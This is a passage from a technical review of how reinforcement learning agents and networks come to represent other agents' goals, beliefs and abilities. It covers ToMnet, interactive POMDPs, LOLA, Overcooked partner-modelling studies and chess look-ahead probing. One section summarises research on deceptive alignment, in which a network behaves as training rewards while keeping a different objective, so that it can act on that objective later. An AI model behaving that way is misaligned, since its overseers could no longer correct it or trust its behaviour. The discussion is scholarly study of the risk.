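*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent observe everything, and also allows agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. But the goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This distinction matters when the agent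 has a partner. The goal of helping the partner get what it wants refers to a hidden state, but most games reward goals that refer only to what the agent can see, such as being on the same square as the partner.

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* comes closest to a positive result. In its repaired version of the theorem, the regulator receives information in two stages and has to remember whatever it will need from the first. It makes the best possible decisions while storing as little as it can. The later information determines which of many tasks it faces, and these tasks are varied enough that any difference in what it should have concluded from the earlier information would change the best action in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible states of the system.

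Suppose the regulator is an observer in the two-object game. It watches the partner, then learns the objects' current positions and its own task. If its tasks are varied enough, its memory must carry the probability that the partner wants A, which was 16/17 after two steps to the left. "Equivalent" still allows the memory to take different forms. Each step to the left multiplies the odds on A by four, so the observer could store just the number of left steps minus the number of right steps. This count looks just like a record of a habit, and it works as an estimate of a goal only because the observer combines it with the new layout. If the objects had also moved while the observer was watching, it would have to count steps towards A minus steps towards B.

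No trained network decides perfectly or stores only the information it needs, so the result applies to real systems only as a guide. It does suggest that a network is most likely to represent its partner's goal when the task makes that goal matter in many different ways. This fits experiments in which agents formed partner models only in tasks of that kind.

### Modelling an agent that models you

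One can also build a model of the partner into an agent and see what that requires. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends a standard account of planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP cannot see the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and uses those probabilities to choose actions. It treats other agents only as noise in how the world changes. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to different models of the other agents.

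These models come in two kinds. Subintentional models predict the other agent's behaviour without assuming it has goals, for example by treating every action as equally likely. Intentional models assume that the other agent has beliefs and preferences and acts rationally, and predict its behaviour from these assumptions. After each step, an agent that uses intentional models has to revise its beliefs as follows.

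1. For each candidate model of the other agent, it works out what that agent would have done.
2. It predicts how the actions of both would have changed the world.
3. For each thing the other agent might have observed as a result, it works out how the other's beliefs would have changed.
4. It weights all these possibilities by how well they fit what it has just observed itself.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. An agent can open a door or, for a reward of −1, listen for the tiger's growl, which it locates correctly 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each agent can usually hear a creak when the other opens a door.

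An agent that treats the other as noise assumes that, on every turn, the other will listen with probability 0.8 and open each door with probability 0.1. An agent with an intentional model can do better. In one case, after listening once and hearing a growl but no creak, it works out that the other will listen next with probability 0.97, so the growl will probably still be informative. Modelling the other agent brings no benefit when only one step remains. With two steps left, it helps because the other will behave differently as time runs out, and with three, it also helps to track what the other has learned. However, the modelling agent in this game knows the other's payoffs from the start and is unsure only about the other's beliefs. The example therefore shows the value of tracking beliefs when the goal is known, but provides little evidence about inferring goals.

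If the other agent is modelling too, its beliefs include beliefs about the first agent, which include beliefs about the other agent, without end. Infinitely nested beliefs are not computable in general, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi relate this to the self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They therefore limit the nesting to a finite depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats others as noise. A level-1 agent can model others as level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can model them as level-1 agents, and so on. As a result, an agent may fail to predict an opponent that reasons at a deeper level than it does.

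Each level of nesting multiplies the computation required. If the agent considers M models at every level, reasoning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and even one is hard to solve. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) explains that nesting worsens two difficulties planners already face: the huge number of states to consider, and the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed for beliefs by sampling some at each level instead of tracking them all, but this does not reduce the number of plans.

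How many levels of nested modeling a component needs depends on what it interacts with. A model that writes code can represent a fixed set of tests without any nesting, because the tests have no beliefs about the program they score. A grader that looks for signs of cheating relies on expectations about the model that wrote the code, so predicting the grader well may take another level.

### Knowing an objective without adopting it

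A grader used in training also differs from a partner in that its scores help shape the network that might model it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what follows if training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The network's objective need not match the one that training rewards, because training selects the network for its outputs.

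Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the training objective can enter such a network. The network *internalises* the training objective if training changes the network's own objective until it matches. The network *models* the training objective if that objective becomes part of the network's model of the world, while the network's own objective may remain different. Training can store this information in the weights, since even a little information about what earns reward helps the network score well. The network might also get this information from its inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology share prices might receive data on current AI methods and learn from it how systems like itself are trained.

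A network that models the training objective may have reason to act on it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that runs through a small grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training covers only the first two runs, and after each one it replaces the agent's objective if the agent went to B. If the agent goes to B in the first run, it gets there only once, because it will have A as its objective from then on. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this will go to A during training, as its designers hope. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and name three conditions for it.

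1. The network's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise, it has no reason to care what training does to it.
2. The network must be able to model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and must have some idea of what that objective is. It doesn't need to know about the training algorithm itself.
3. The network must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Otherwise, it gains nothing by waiting.

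Only the second condition is about representing another component's goal. The other two concern the network's own objective and its expectations, so finding that a model represents its grader would not show that it is deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely, and they say it is unclear when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates. They are concerned mainly because a network that already acts on its knowledge of the training objective will score well whatever its own objective is, so training then does little to correct that objective. This argument is informal, and it matters a good deal whether the network gains this knowledge before or after it develops an objective close to the intended one.

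A network that has internalised the objective of collecting apples need not contain any information about a grader that rewards apples. But if a network instead models the grader's objective, it does contain such information, and it represents the grader's goal if it uses that information to choose outputs.

It is less clear that one could tell the two apart inside a network. Hubinger and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which training changes the network's objective so that it "points to" its model of the training objective. The network would then pursue the training objective as represented in that model. Suppose that changing a tiny fraction of a network's weights made it pursue a completely different aim just as skilfully. Those weights might have encoded an internalised objective, or they might have been the pointer that selected one of the many objectives the network represents.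 The distinction also assumes that the network keeps its objective separate from its knowledge. An optimizer does so by definition, but a trained network may not be an optimizer, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that its behaviour cannot determine where the division lies.

The network should behave differently in each case when its beliefs about the training objective change. If it has internalised the old objective, it should carry on as before. If its objective is whatever training rewards, its behaviour should change to match the new belief. If it models the training objective only to protect some other aim, its behaviour should also change, but only while it expects its score to affect what happens to it.

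## Reinforcement learning agents built to model other agents

The designers of an interactive POMDP write its models of other agents by hand. Designers can instead include a component for such a model in a neural network and have the network learn the model through training. Each system below has a component or learning rule meant to work out another agent's goal, its policy or how it will learn. Experiments on these systems can show that a network can learn such things from behaviour, and whether knowing them improves play, but not that an ordinary agent trained only to earn reward would do the same, because the designers decided in advance what the system should model.

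### An observer that predicts

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, an observer made of three networks. It predicts what other agents will do as they move around a small grid, without acting itself. It receives the whole grid and every move, but not the agents' rewards, policies or identities.

1. The character net reads episodes from the agent's past and turns them into a short list of numbers, the character embedding. This can capture lasting traits, such as which object the agent prefers.
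2. The mental state net reads the current episode so far and produces a second embedding. This can capture temporary things, such as what the agent has seen since the episode began.
3. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current grid. It outputs the probability of each possible next move, the probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of where the agent is likely to go.

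Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three networks together to predict accurately. For the next move, the training loss was −log p, where p is the probability ToMnet assigned to the move the agent made. Baker and colleagues built a model of goals and planning into their observer, but ToMnet had to learn any such model from its prediction errors.

The first test of goals used 11 by 11 grids with random walls and four objects. Taking an object ended the episode and earned a reward that varied from agent to agent, and nearly every agent strongly preferred just one object. Each move carried a penalty of 0.01, and the agents planned perfectly. After observing a single past episode, ToMnet roughly predicted the agent's behavior in a new grid. In a harder version, it received only isolated moves, one from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with the number of moves. When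 Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had similar embeddings, even if ToMnet was trained only to predict the next move.

A record of past moves would be of little use here, because the objects were in new places each time. ToMnet's predictions also depended on the agent's circumstances. If walls trapped an agent with an object it had no preference for, ToMnet predicted that the agent would take it anyway, which ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further moves. In another experiment, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 reward per move and so usually took the nearest object. After observing an agent walk a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would choose orange again from anywhere on the new grid. After observing an agent take the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take something nearby,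 which is reasonable because a short walk is weak evidence of a preference.

Perfect planners are easy to read, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning and had ToMnet watch those. These agents had to reach a marked square, the subgoal, before taking their preferred object. Some were blind but had a memory, some could see a 5 by 5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and then faced 120 new ones. (The new agents came from only 30 separately trained networks. Switching the object colours in a network's input turned it into four agents with different preferences.)

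For the new agents, the average loss on the next move was 1.12 with neither embedding, 0.86 with only the character net, 0.98 with only the mental state net and 0.73 with both. Using both raised the typical probability that ToMnet gave to the agent's actual move from about 33% to 48%. The researchers then shuffled the character embeddings, so that the prediction net received one agent's embedding while predicting another agent. This raised the next-move loss to 1.69, or a typical probability of about 18%, which is worse than guessing evenly among the five possible moves. It also raised the loss on which object the agent would take from 0.14 to 0.78.

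The shuffle is an intervention that shows the prediction net uses the character embedding. It doesn't isolate the goal, because the embedding also contains information about whether the agent is blind or has a memory. In a version of ToMnet with a compressed embedding, two of the numbers encoded the kind of agent and two others encoded the preferred object. Changing only the numbers for the preferred object would have been a cleaner test of whether ToMnet meets the condition of use for goals.

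### Swaps that the agent cannot see

To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues added a small chance that the four objects would swap places when the agent reached the subgoal. They built a grid version of the Sally–Anne test, in which an agent that prefers the blue object sees it, walks away to the subgoal, and would normally go back to the object. If a swap happens within the 5 by 5 window the agent can see, it becomes much less likely to turn back. If the swap happens further away, the agent's next move does not change, because it still acts on the old layout.

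ToMnet had access to every swap, so predictions based on the world alone would have been wrong when a swap was out of the agent's view. It correctly predicted that agents would respond to swaps in view and carry on as before after swaps out of view. In randomly generated mazes, it made the same distinction less sharply, predicting that swaps out of view would also affect the agent somewhat.

In this test, however, the swaps an agent could not see were also the distant ones. ToMnet could therefore have predicted about as well with a rule that agents ignore distant changes as with a model of what each agent had seen, and the blurred boundary fits such a rule. Some evidence goes against the distance rule. When ToMnet was trained on agents with windows of different sizes, it inferred how far each could see from its past behaviour and adjusted its predictions to match. An agent with a 9 by 9 window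 can see a swap three squares away, but an agent with a 3 by 3 window cannot, so a distance rule would have to adapt to each agent. Hiding a nearby swap behind a screen would separate distance from visibility.

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin are more sceptical. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), they describe ToMnet-N, a variant with no mental state net that trains on more varied maps. It also predicted agents' paths accurately in a false-belief test, but they attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, noting that about a tenth of the training data was false-belief scenarios.

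The original experiments included a control that bears on this objection. Rabinowitz and colleagues retrained ToMnet on episodes without swaps, and its test predictions followed the same pattern, so it cannot have just memorised how agents respond to swaps. A simpler explanation is still possible. Without swaps in training, objects stay where they were earlier in the episode, so the network can predict just as well by reading the positions of distant objects from its record of earlier steps. Its test predictions would then look as though it were attributing an outdated belief.

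Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained agents to report where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. When objects were swapped out of an agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would report the wrong locations. But the reports did not influence what the agents did. This kind of training also requires access to the other agent's beliefs, which is rarely available outside a laboratory.

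### Running one's own policy backwards

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method in which players infer each other's goals during a game and use them to choose their own moves. ToMnet, by contrast, did not have to act on its predictions.

Each player's network takes the state of the game, the player's own goal and its current estimate of the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each move. After the other player moves, the first player runs the same network from the other's position, with the two goals swapped. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the estimated goal, usually in ten small steps, to make the observed move more likely. The player then uses the most likely goal as an input when choosing its next move.

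This resembles the empathy explanation that Premack and Woodruff considered for Sarah's choices, in which she chose what she would do in the actor's place. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring goals from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent plans. Here, the assumption is that the other player plans in the same way as the player modelling it. That was fair in these experiments because the players had trained in the same way. Raileanu and colleagues left players with different abilities or strategies to later work.

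In their coin game, two players collect coins of three colours. Each has a secret colour, and both receive the same reward,

R = A² + B² − C²,

where A and B are the numbers of coins collected in the two players' colours and C is the number in the third colour. A player therefore has to infer its partner's colour to know which of the other coins are worth taking.

Raileanu and colleagues compared their method, in which a player estimates its partner's goal, with three others. The first player had no explicit model of its partner. The second had an extra output that predicted the partner's next move, and the third received the internal state of a separate network trained to make that prediction. All three collected as many worthless coins as coins in their partner's colour, although the two that predicted moves were right about half the time. The players that estimated goals collected significantly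 more coins in their partner's colour than worthless ones, but did worse than a player told its partner's goal.

So learning to predict the partner's moves did not give these players a usable representation of the partner's goal, whereas ToMnet's embeddings grouped agents by goal even when it was trained only to predict their next moves. This may be because ToMnet's input showed the same agent pursuing the same goal in several layouts, while each coin game set new goals and gave each player only ten moves.

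The method also helped in a competitive game where two players needed some of the same scarce ingredients. Players that estimated goals won about 75–80% of games against the three other kinds of player, which won 15–20%. Their lead was smaller in a cooperative game where one player had to hold a door open for the other, because a player had to learn both roles before its own policy could help it predict its partner's behaviour. Across the three games, the estimate settled on the right goal and stayed there in about 60–80% of episodes.

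These players represent goals literally, since the network has an input reserved for the other player's goal. The designers supply a fixed list of possible goals. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such a list is unavailable in many environments.

### Anticipating how an opponent will learn

An opponent's policy may also change, and a player can try to influence how. The standard example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A naive learner adjusts its policy to earn more against the opponent's current policy, and two naive learners usually end up defecting.

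Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that takes the opponent's next adjustment into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected rewards. A naive opponent will change its parameters by

Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where η is its learning rate. A LOLA player tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that change. If each policy has just one parameter, this adds a term to the player's own update that is proportional to

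(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor is how much the player gains when the opponent's parameter rises. The second is how the player's own parameter affects the opponent's incentive to raise it. Suppose θ₂ is the opponent's tendency to cooperate and θ₁ is the player's tendency to repay cooperation. The player gains if the opponent cooperates more, and repaying cooperation gives the opponent more reason to do so, so both factors are positive. The player therefore learns to repay cooperation more often, even if that slightly lowers its immediate reward. Two LOLA players typically learn tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, and so they cooperate.

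LOLA represents the opponent's learning step. To calculate this step, it needs the opponent's payoffs, V₂, which the designers provide. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that one version estimates the opponent's policy from its moves, so it doesn't need access to the opponent's parameters. This version still receives the payoffs. The information about the opponent's goal is therefore in the learning rule, and the resulting policy need not contain it. Tit-for-tat, for example, requires only a memory of the opponent's last move.

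LOLA's rule also assumes a naive opponent, which is false when two LOLA players meet. According to *COLA* (2022), each then behaves "arrogantly", trying to steer the other's learning without accounting for the other's attempts to do the same. Agents in an interactive POMDP have the same problem with opponents that reason at a deeper level. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning. A later method, M-FOS, looks further ahead by treating the choice of each new policy as a move in a longer game.

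Another successor, Advantage Alignment, works with estimates of what is good for the opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds to the usual measure of how good a move is for the player a term proportional to

(how well earlier moves went for the player) × (how good this move is for the opponent).

The method favours moves that help the opponent if the game has gone well for the player so far, and moves that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly. This requires an estimate of the opponent's interests, which comes closer to representing a goal than a prediction of the opponent's next learning step does.

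Once trained, the most recent method in this line needs no information about the opponent's payoffs, policy or learning rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as the learning rule. After each match, the network takes the moves and the player's own policy and payoffs as input, and outputs a change to that policy. During training, the researchers rewarded the network for the player's results over 100 matches against a mix of opponents, including naive learners and copies of itself.

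In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the player and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the player in 16.4%. When the player used its final policy from the start and never changed it, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The way the player changed its policy over time had therefore induced the cooperation. Against a copy of itself, the player settled into almost complete mutual cooperation. In a tournament of five games, it had the best average score, even though some rivals had access to their opponents' policies.

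Lee and colleagues did not test whether the network represents its opponent's goal, although this behaviour looks like that of a player that understands what its opponent wants. The network may have learned a routine that works on naive learners in this game. The prisoner's dilemma is also symmetric, so the player's own payoffs match the opponent's. In the most complex game they tried, a grid version of the dilemma, the network learned something very close to an ordinary learning rule and did not shape its opponent.

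### When a model of the opponent improves play

Designers have to choose what an opponent model should predict, and the best choice depends on the game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared four options: the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. Their system, MIX, trains a separate network to predict each of these and learns how to weight them.

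The researchers tested MIX, which combines several kinds of prediction, in simplified poker, a chase with three predators, a foraging game and a football scenario with six opponents. Each agent that relied on only one kind of prediction did poorly in at least one game. MIX matched or beat all of them in three games and came second in poker. The best agent in poker predicted the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card. In two of the games, predicting the agent's own rewards mattered most. A prediction of those rewards can reflect how much trouble an opponent is likely to cause without representing what the opponent wants.

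Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to MIX's internal state to identify the current opponent. In the three games they probed, its accuracy was well above chance and higher than that of the same probe on an untrained network. But these opponents did not differ in their goals. In poker, all six had the goal of winning and differed only in how often they bluffed with the lowest card and called a bet with the middle one. In the chase and foraging games, the researchers varied how the opponents played but kept each game's rewards the same. The result therefore shows that MIX distinguishes between policies, but not whether it would represent different goals.

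In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) test the modelling of goals more directly. A learner and an opponent compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid, and each can see only nearby squares. One network takes up to 50 of the learner's past observations and produces a heatmap of the probability that the opponent is heading for each square. To train it, they waited until each game ended, then labelled the earlier steps with the food the opponent later reached. The learner's main network chooses moves from a picture of the grid that includes the heatmap as an extra layer.

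The learner trained against a greedy forager that went for the nearest food. It then also played a forager that chose food at random, and a tracker that could see the whole grid and tried to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner did. Petran and Edelkamp set the heatmap to zero after training to find out how much the learner relied on it. The table gives the learner's lead over a similar learner without a heatmap, in items of food per game, on a map with seven widely spaced items. Players could see two squares away in thick fog and five squares away in thin fog.

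| Opponent | Fog | Lead with heatmap | Lead with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy forager | thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The heatmap helped most against foragers. It added little against the tracker, whose target depends on the learner's position, which the learner already has. Blanking the heatmap hurt the learner's performance more in thick fog, when its own observations were less informative. On a map with five items close together, the heatmap made little difference as long as training went well, because a learner that lost one item could quickly reach another.

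These figures come from a training method that worked reliably for both learners. With a less stable method, the learner without a heatmap often trained badly, while the learner with one never collapsed. It also kept much of its lead when the heatmap was blanked, so the opponent model must have helped during training as well as during play.

The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the learner uses the opponent's goal. Each result averages only three training runs, and the lead against the random forager in thick fog was no larger than its standard deviation. The main network never received a blank heatmap in training, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. The heatmap also draws on past observations that the other learner did not receive. A more informative test would be to move the heatmap's peak to a different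 item of food and see whether the learner plays as it would against an opponent heading there.

Building a goal model into an agent does not guarantee that the agent will use it. In preliminary runs, Petran and Edelkamp trained the heatmap network and the main network together from scratch. The early heatmaps were little better than noise, so the main network learned to ignore them and rarely began using them later. They solved this by training the heatmap network first.

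## Reinforcement learning agents that come to model partners without being built to

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no input for its partner's goal, and its training does not reward it for predicting the partner's actions. If it still learns information about the partner, that information either helped it earn reward or was a by-product of something else that did. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in agents that cook together in a video game.

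### An agent that assigns the work

In the game Overcooked-AI, two agents share a small kitchen and earn reward for every soup they deliver. They have two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the finished soup. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained one agent, the learner, with many partners that differed in how quickly they worked at each subtask. A partner with a cooldown of 9 at serving, for example, had to wait nine timesteps between serving actions. Partners' cooldowns ranged from 1 to 9 in training and from 0 to 10 in testing, when all the partners were new to the learner. The learner's own cooldown was always 2.

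The learner had an extra action that set which subtask its partner worked on. It could not see the cooldowns, so it had to work out from the partner's behaviour what the partner was good at. Its network was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory of 128 numbers from each timestep to the next. The learner was rewarded for delivering soups and, early in training, for steps towards a soup, such as putting onions in the pot.

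Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this learner with three others:

- a learner with no memory
- a learner with a memory that trained with only one partner
- a learner with a memory that trained with the full range of partners but could not assign subtasks.

Across five kitchen layouts, the full learner delivered more soup than the learner with no memory and the one trained with a single partner. It was also better at keeping partners on the subtask they did faster. A snapshot of the kitchen does not show how fast the partner is, so the learner was probably storing something about the partner's past work and using it to assign subtasks.

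Training with varied partners also led to cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), because the agents learned to adapt to each co-player within an episode. Unlike LOLA, the method did not need a built-in assumption about how the other player learns. This evidence is behavioural, so it does not show what the agents represent about their co-players.

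### Influence over the partner

Mon-Williams and colleagues examined what the learners' memories contained by recording them in episodes with 46 partners and training linear probes to predict each partner's speed at each subtask from the recordings. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the learner gained experience of its partner, and it rose most for the full learner. Accuracy was much lower for the learner that could not assign subtasks, although it had trained with the same range of partners.

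The study's central finding is that a learner encoded its partners' abilities well only if it met many different partners and could also use what it learned about them. The repaired good regulator theorem would lead one to expect this second condition. The learner's own speed mattered for a similar reason. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made the learner faster, it settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn the game at all.

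But the comparison is weakened by the fact that the two learners differed in what they could observe as well as in what they could influence. The learner that could not assign subtasks saw its partner do one of them for the first half and the other for the second half, while the full learner chose what its partner did. The full learner's memory may also have contained its own decisions. If it usually assigns fast servers to serving, a probe could partly recover the partner's speed from a record of the assignment. A fairer test would show both learners the same sequence of subtasks and probe their memories before the full learner makes its first choice.

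Another result suggests that some of the information was a by-product. Training with a single partner gave the learner no incentive to distinguish between partners, yet its memory contained more information about their speeds than the memory of the learner without influence. Fast and slow partners leave a kitchen in different states, and a recurrent network may keep traces of those states whether or not they are useful. The researchers could have measured this effect by probing an untrained network, which would also carry such traces, but their baseline used only random numbers.

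### A change of partner, and agents that cannot see

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a learner on episodes of 600 timesteps, and in half of them the partner changed at an unpredictable moment. They then tested it with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and replaced this partner at timestep 300 with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell after the switch and then recovered in all three layouts tested. The learner mostly assigned ingredients to the first partner and serving to the second. Its memory at first resembled the memories it formed with a constant partner of the first type, and later came to resemble those it formed with a constant partner of the second type.

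This rules out a learner that never revises its early impression of its partner. But a learner could also recover by following a simple rule, such as giving the partner the other job whenever soup stops arriving. To follow that rule, it would have to remember recent progress but not estimate the partner's speed at each subtask. The change in the learner's memory doesn't show whether it makes such estimates, because the partner was doing a different job by then, and that alone could have changed the memory.

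Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own location, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and varied in how often they acted at random. With six new partners, three competent and three erratic, the blind agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Blind agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and those without a memory delivered 1.08.

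An agent in this position can still learn about its partner indirectly, for example by finding soup to collect when it has not added all the onions itself. Memory and varied training partners both improved scores, and the blind agents probably did adjust to their partners' competence, but we cannot tell from scores alone what their memories encoded. This experiment also complicates the conclusion about influence, because these agents had no subtasks to assign. They could still benefit from knowing how competent the partner was, since they could do more of the work themselves when it was erratic. The important condition therefore seems to be that the best action depends on the partner, and assigning subtasks is just one way to meet it.

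### Abilities rather than goals

The study decodes partners' abilities, not their goals. Every partner was working towards the same soups, so a probe had no differences in goals to find. The closest thing to a partner's goal was its current subtask, and the full learner had set that itself. An experiment on goals might give each partner a secret preference for onion or tomato soup and reward the learner for helping to make the soup its partner prefers.

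Mon-Williams and colleagues also did not intervene on the memory. The learner's assignments are good evidence that it used some information about its partner, but they do not show that it used the information the probes found. As future work, they suggest starting an episode with the memory from an earlier episode with the same partner. A memory from an episode with a different partner would be more informative. If the learner uses the information in its memory, then a learner given the memory from an episode with a fast server should assign a slow server to serving until it learns otherwise.

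Interventions of this kind have worked on an agent that plays alone. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to decode an agent's plans in a box-pushing puzzle, then steers the agent's behaviour by changing its activations along the directions the probes found. In one network, the interventions were very successful at the first layer even though the probes were more accurate at later ones, so the layer where probes are most accurate is not always the best place to intervene.

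### Removing what an agent encodes about its partner

Jiang, Gu and colleagues did intervene on agents that cooperate. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (2026), they trained pairs of agents on a task modelled on one they had given to mice. Each agent moved around its own side of a divided arena and had to reach a target square. The pair earned a reward only if both agents activated their targets within two steps of each other, and received a small penalty if just one did. In a control condition, the agents did not need to coordinate.

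The partner's position explained more of the activity in the agents' networks when the agents had to cooperate. This fits the Overcooked result, since a partner's position matters to an agent only if the agent's reward depends on coordinating. Jiang and colleagues then identified a group of "proceed" units, which were most active when both agents were near their targets, and a group of "hold" units, which were most active when the agent was near its target but its partner was still far away.

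Removing either group greatly reduced cooperation, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. As one would expect, agents without their proceed units activated their targets 73% less often, while agents without their hold units activated them about as often as before but missed more, because they no longer waited for the partner.

This is stronger evidence of use than the Overcooked study provides, but it concerns the partner's position rather than its goals. Both agents always had the same aim, and each could see the other's position. The units also combined the partner's position with the agent's own, so they may have encoded the agent's decision to go or wait more than information about the partner.

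Agents can coordinate using superficial information about each other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents whose networks were designed to represent named facts about a teammate, which let the researchers intervene on one fact at a time. The agents coordinated mainly by using the direction their teammate was facing. Agents trained without that fact relied mainly on whether the teammate was holding soup. An agent could use either fact to help predict its teammate's next action without representing what the teammate wants.

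Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied an explorer agent that earned reward for visiting new squares and a chaser that earned reward for colliding with the explorer. As the agents learned to interact, parts of their networks' activity began to rise and fall together. Disrupting the components behind this shared activity substantially reduced the agents' social actions. But activity can be correlated because two agents are responding to the same events. Each agent trained with an opponent whose goal never changed, so the experiment could not show whether the agent's network would distinguish one goal from another.

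### The opponent's replies in a chess network

A chess player has good reason to predict its opponent's moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they used only the network, which takes the current board as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. The version they studied was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, so it is not strictly a reinforcement learning agent. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

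Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each, Leela makes the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and Leela makes the third. The researchers tested the importance of each square by activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the board that made the correct first move a bad one.
2. They ran the network on the changed board and recorded its activations.
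3. They ran it on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
4. They measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct first move.

Replacing the activations at the third move's landing square in one middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square altered on the board, had an average effect of only 0.55. A simple probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Leela therefore represents its own future move and uses it to choose the current one.

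The opponent's reply did not have a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles. They also note that their test could miss an effect, because a player who overlooks the opponent's best reply has no reason to rate the first move lower. The reply landed on the same square as the first move in most of the puzzles, but they found no sign that the reply's square mattered in the rest either.

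*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer puzzles. Probes could read the opponent's replies with high accuracy, so Leela encodes them. But when a reply landed on a square that no other move in the sequence used, patching that square had no significant direct effect. Cruz suggests that the network may use the replies less directly, in a way that patching one square at a time could miss.

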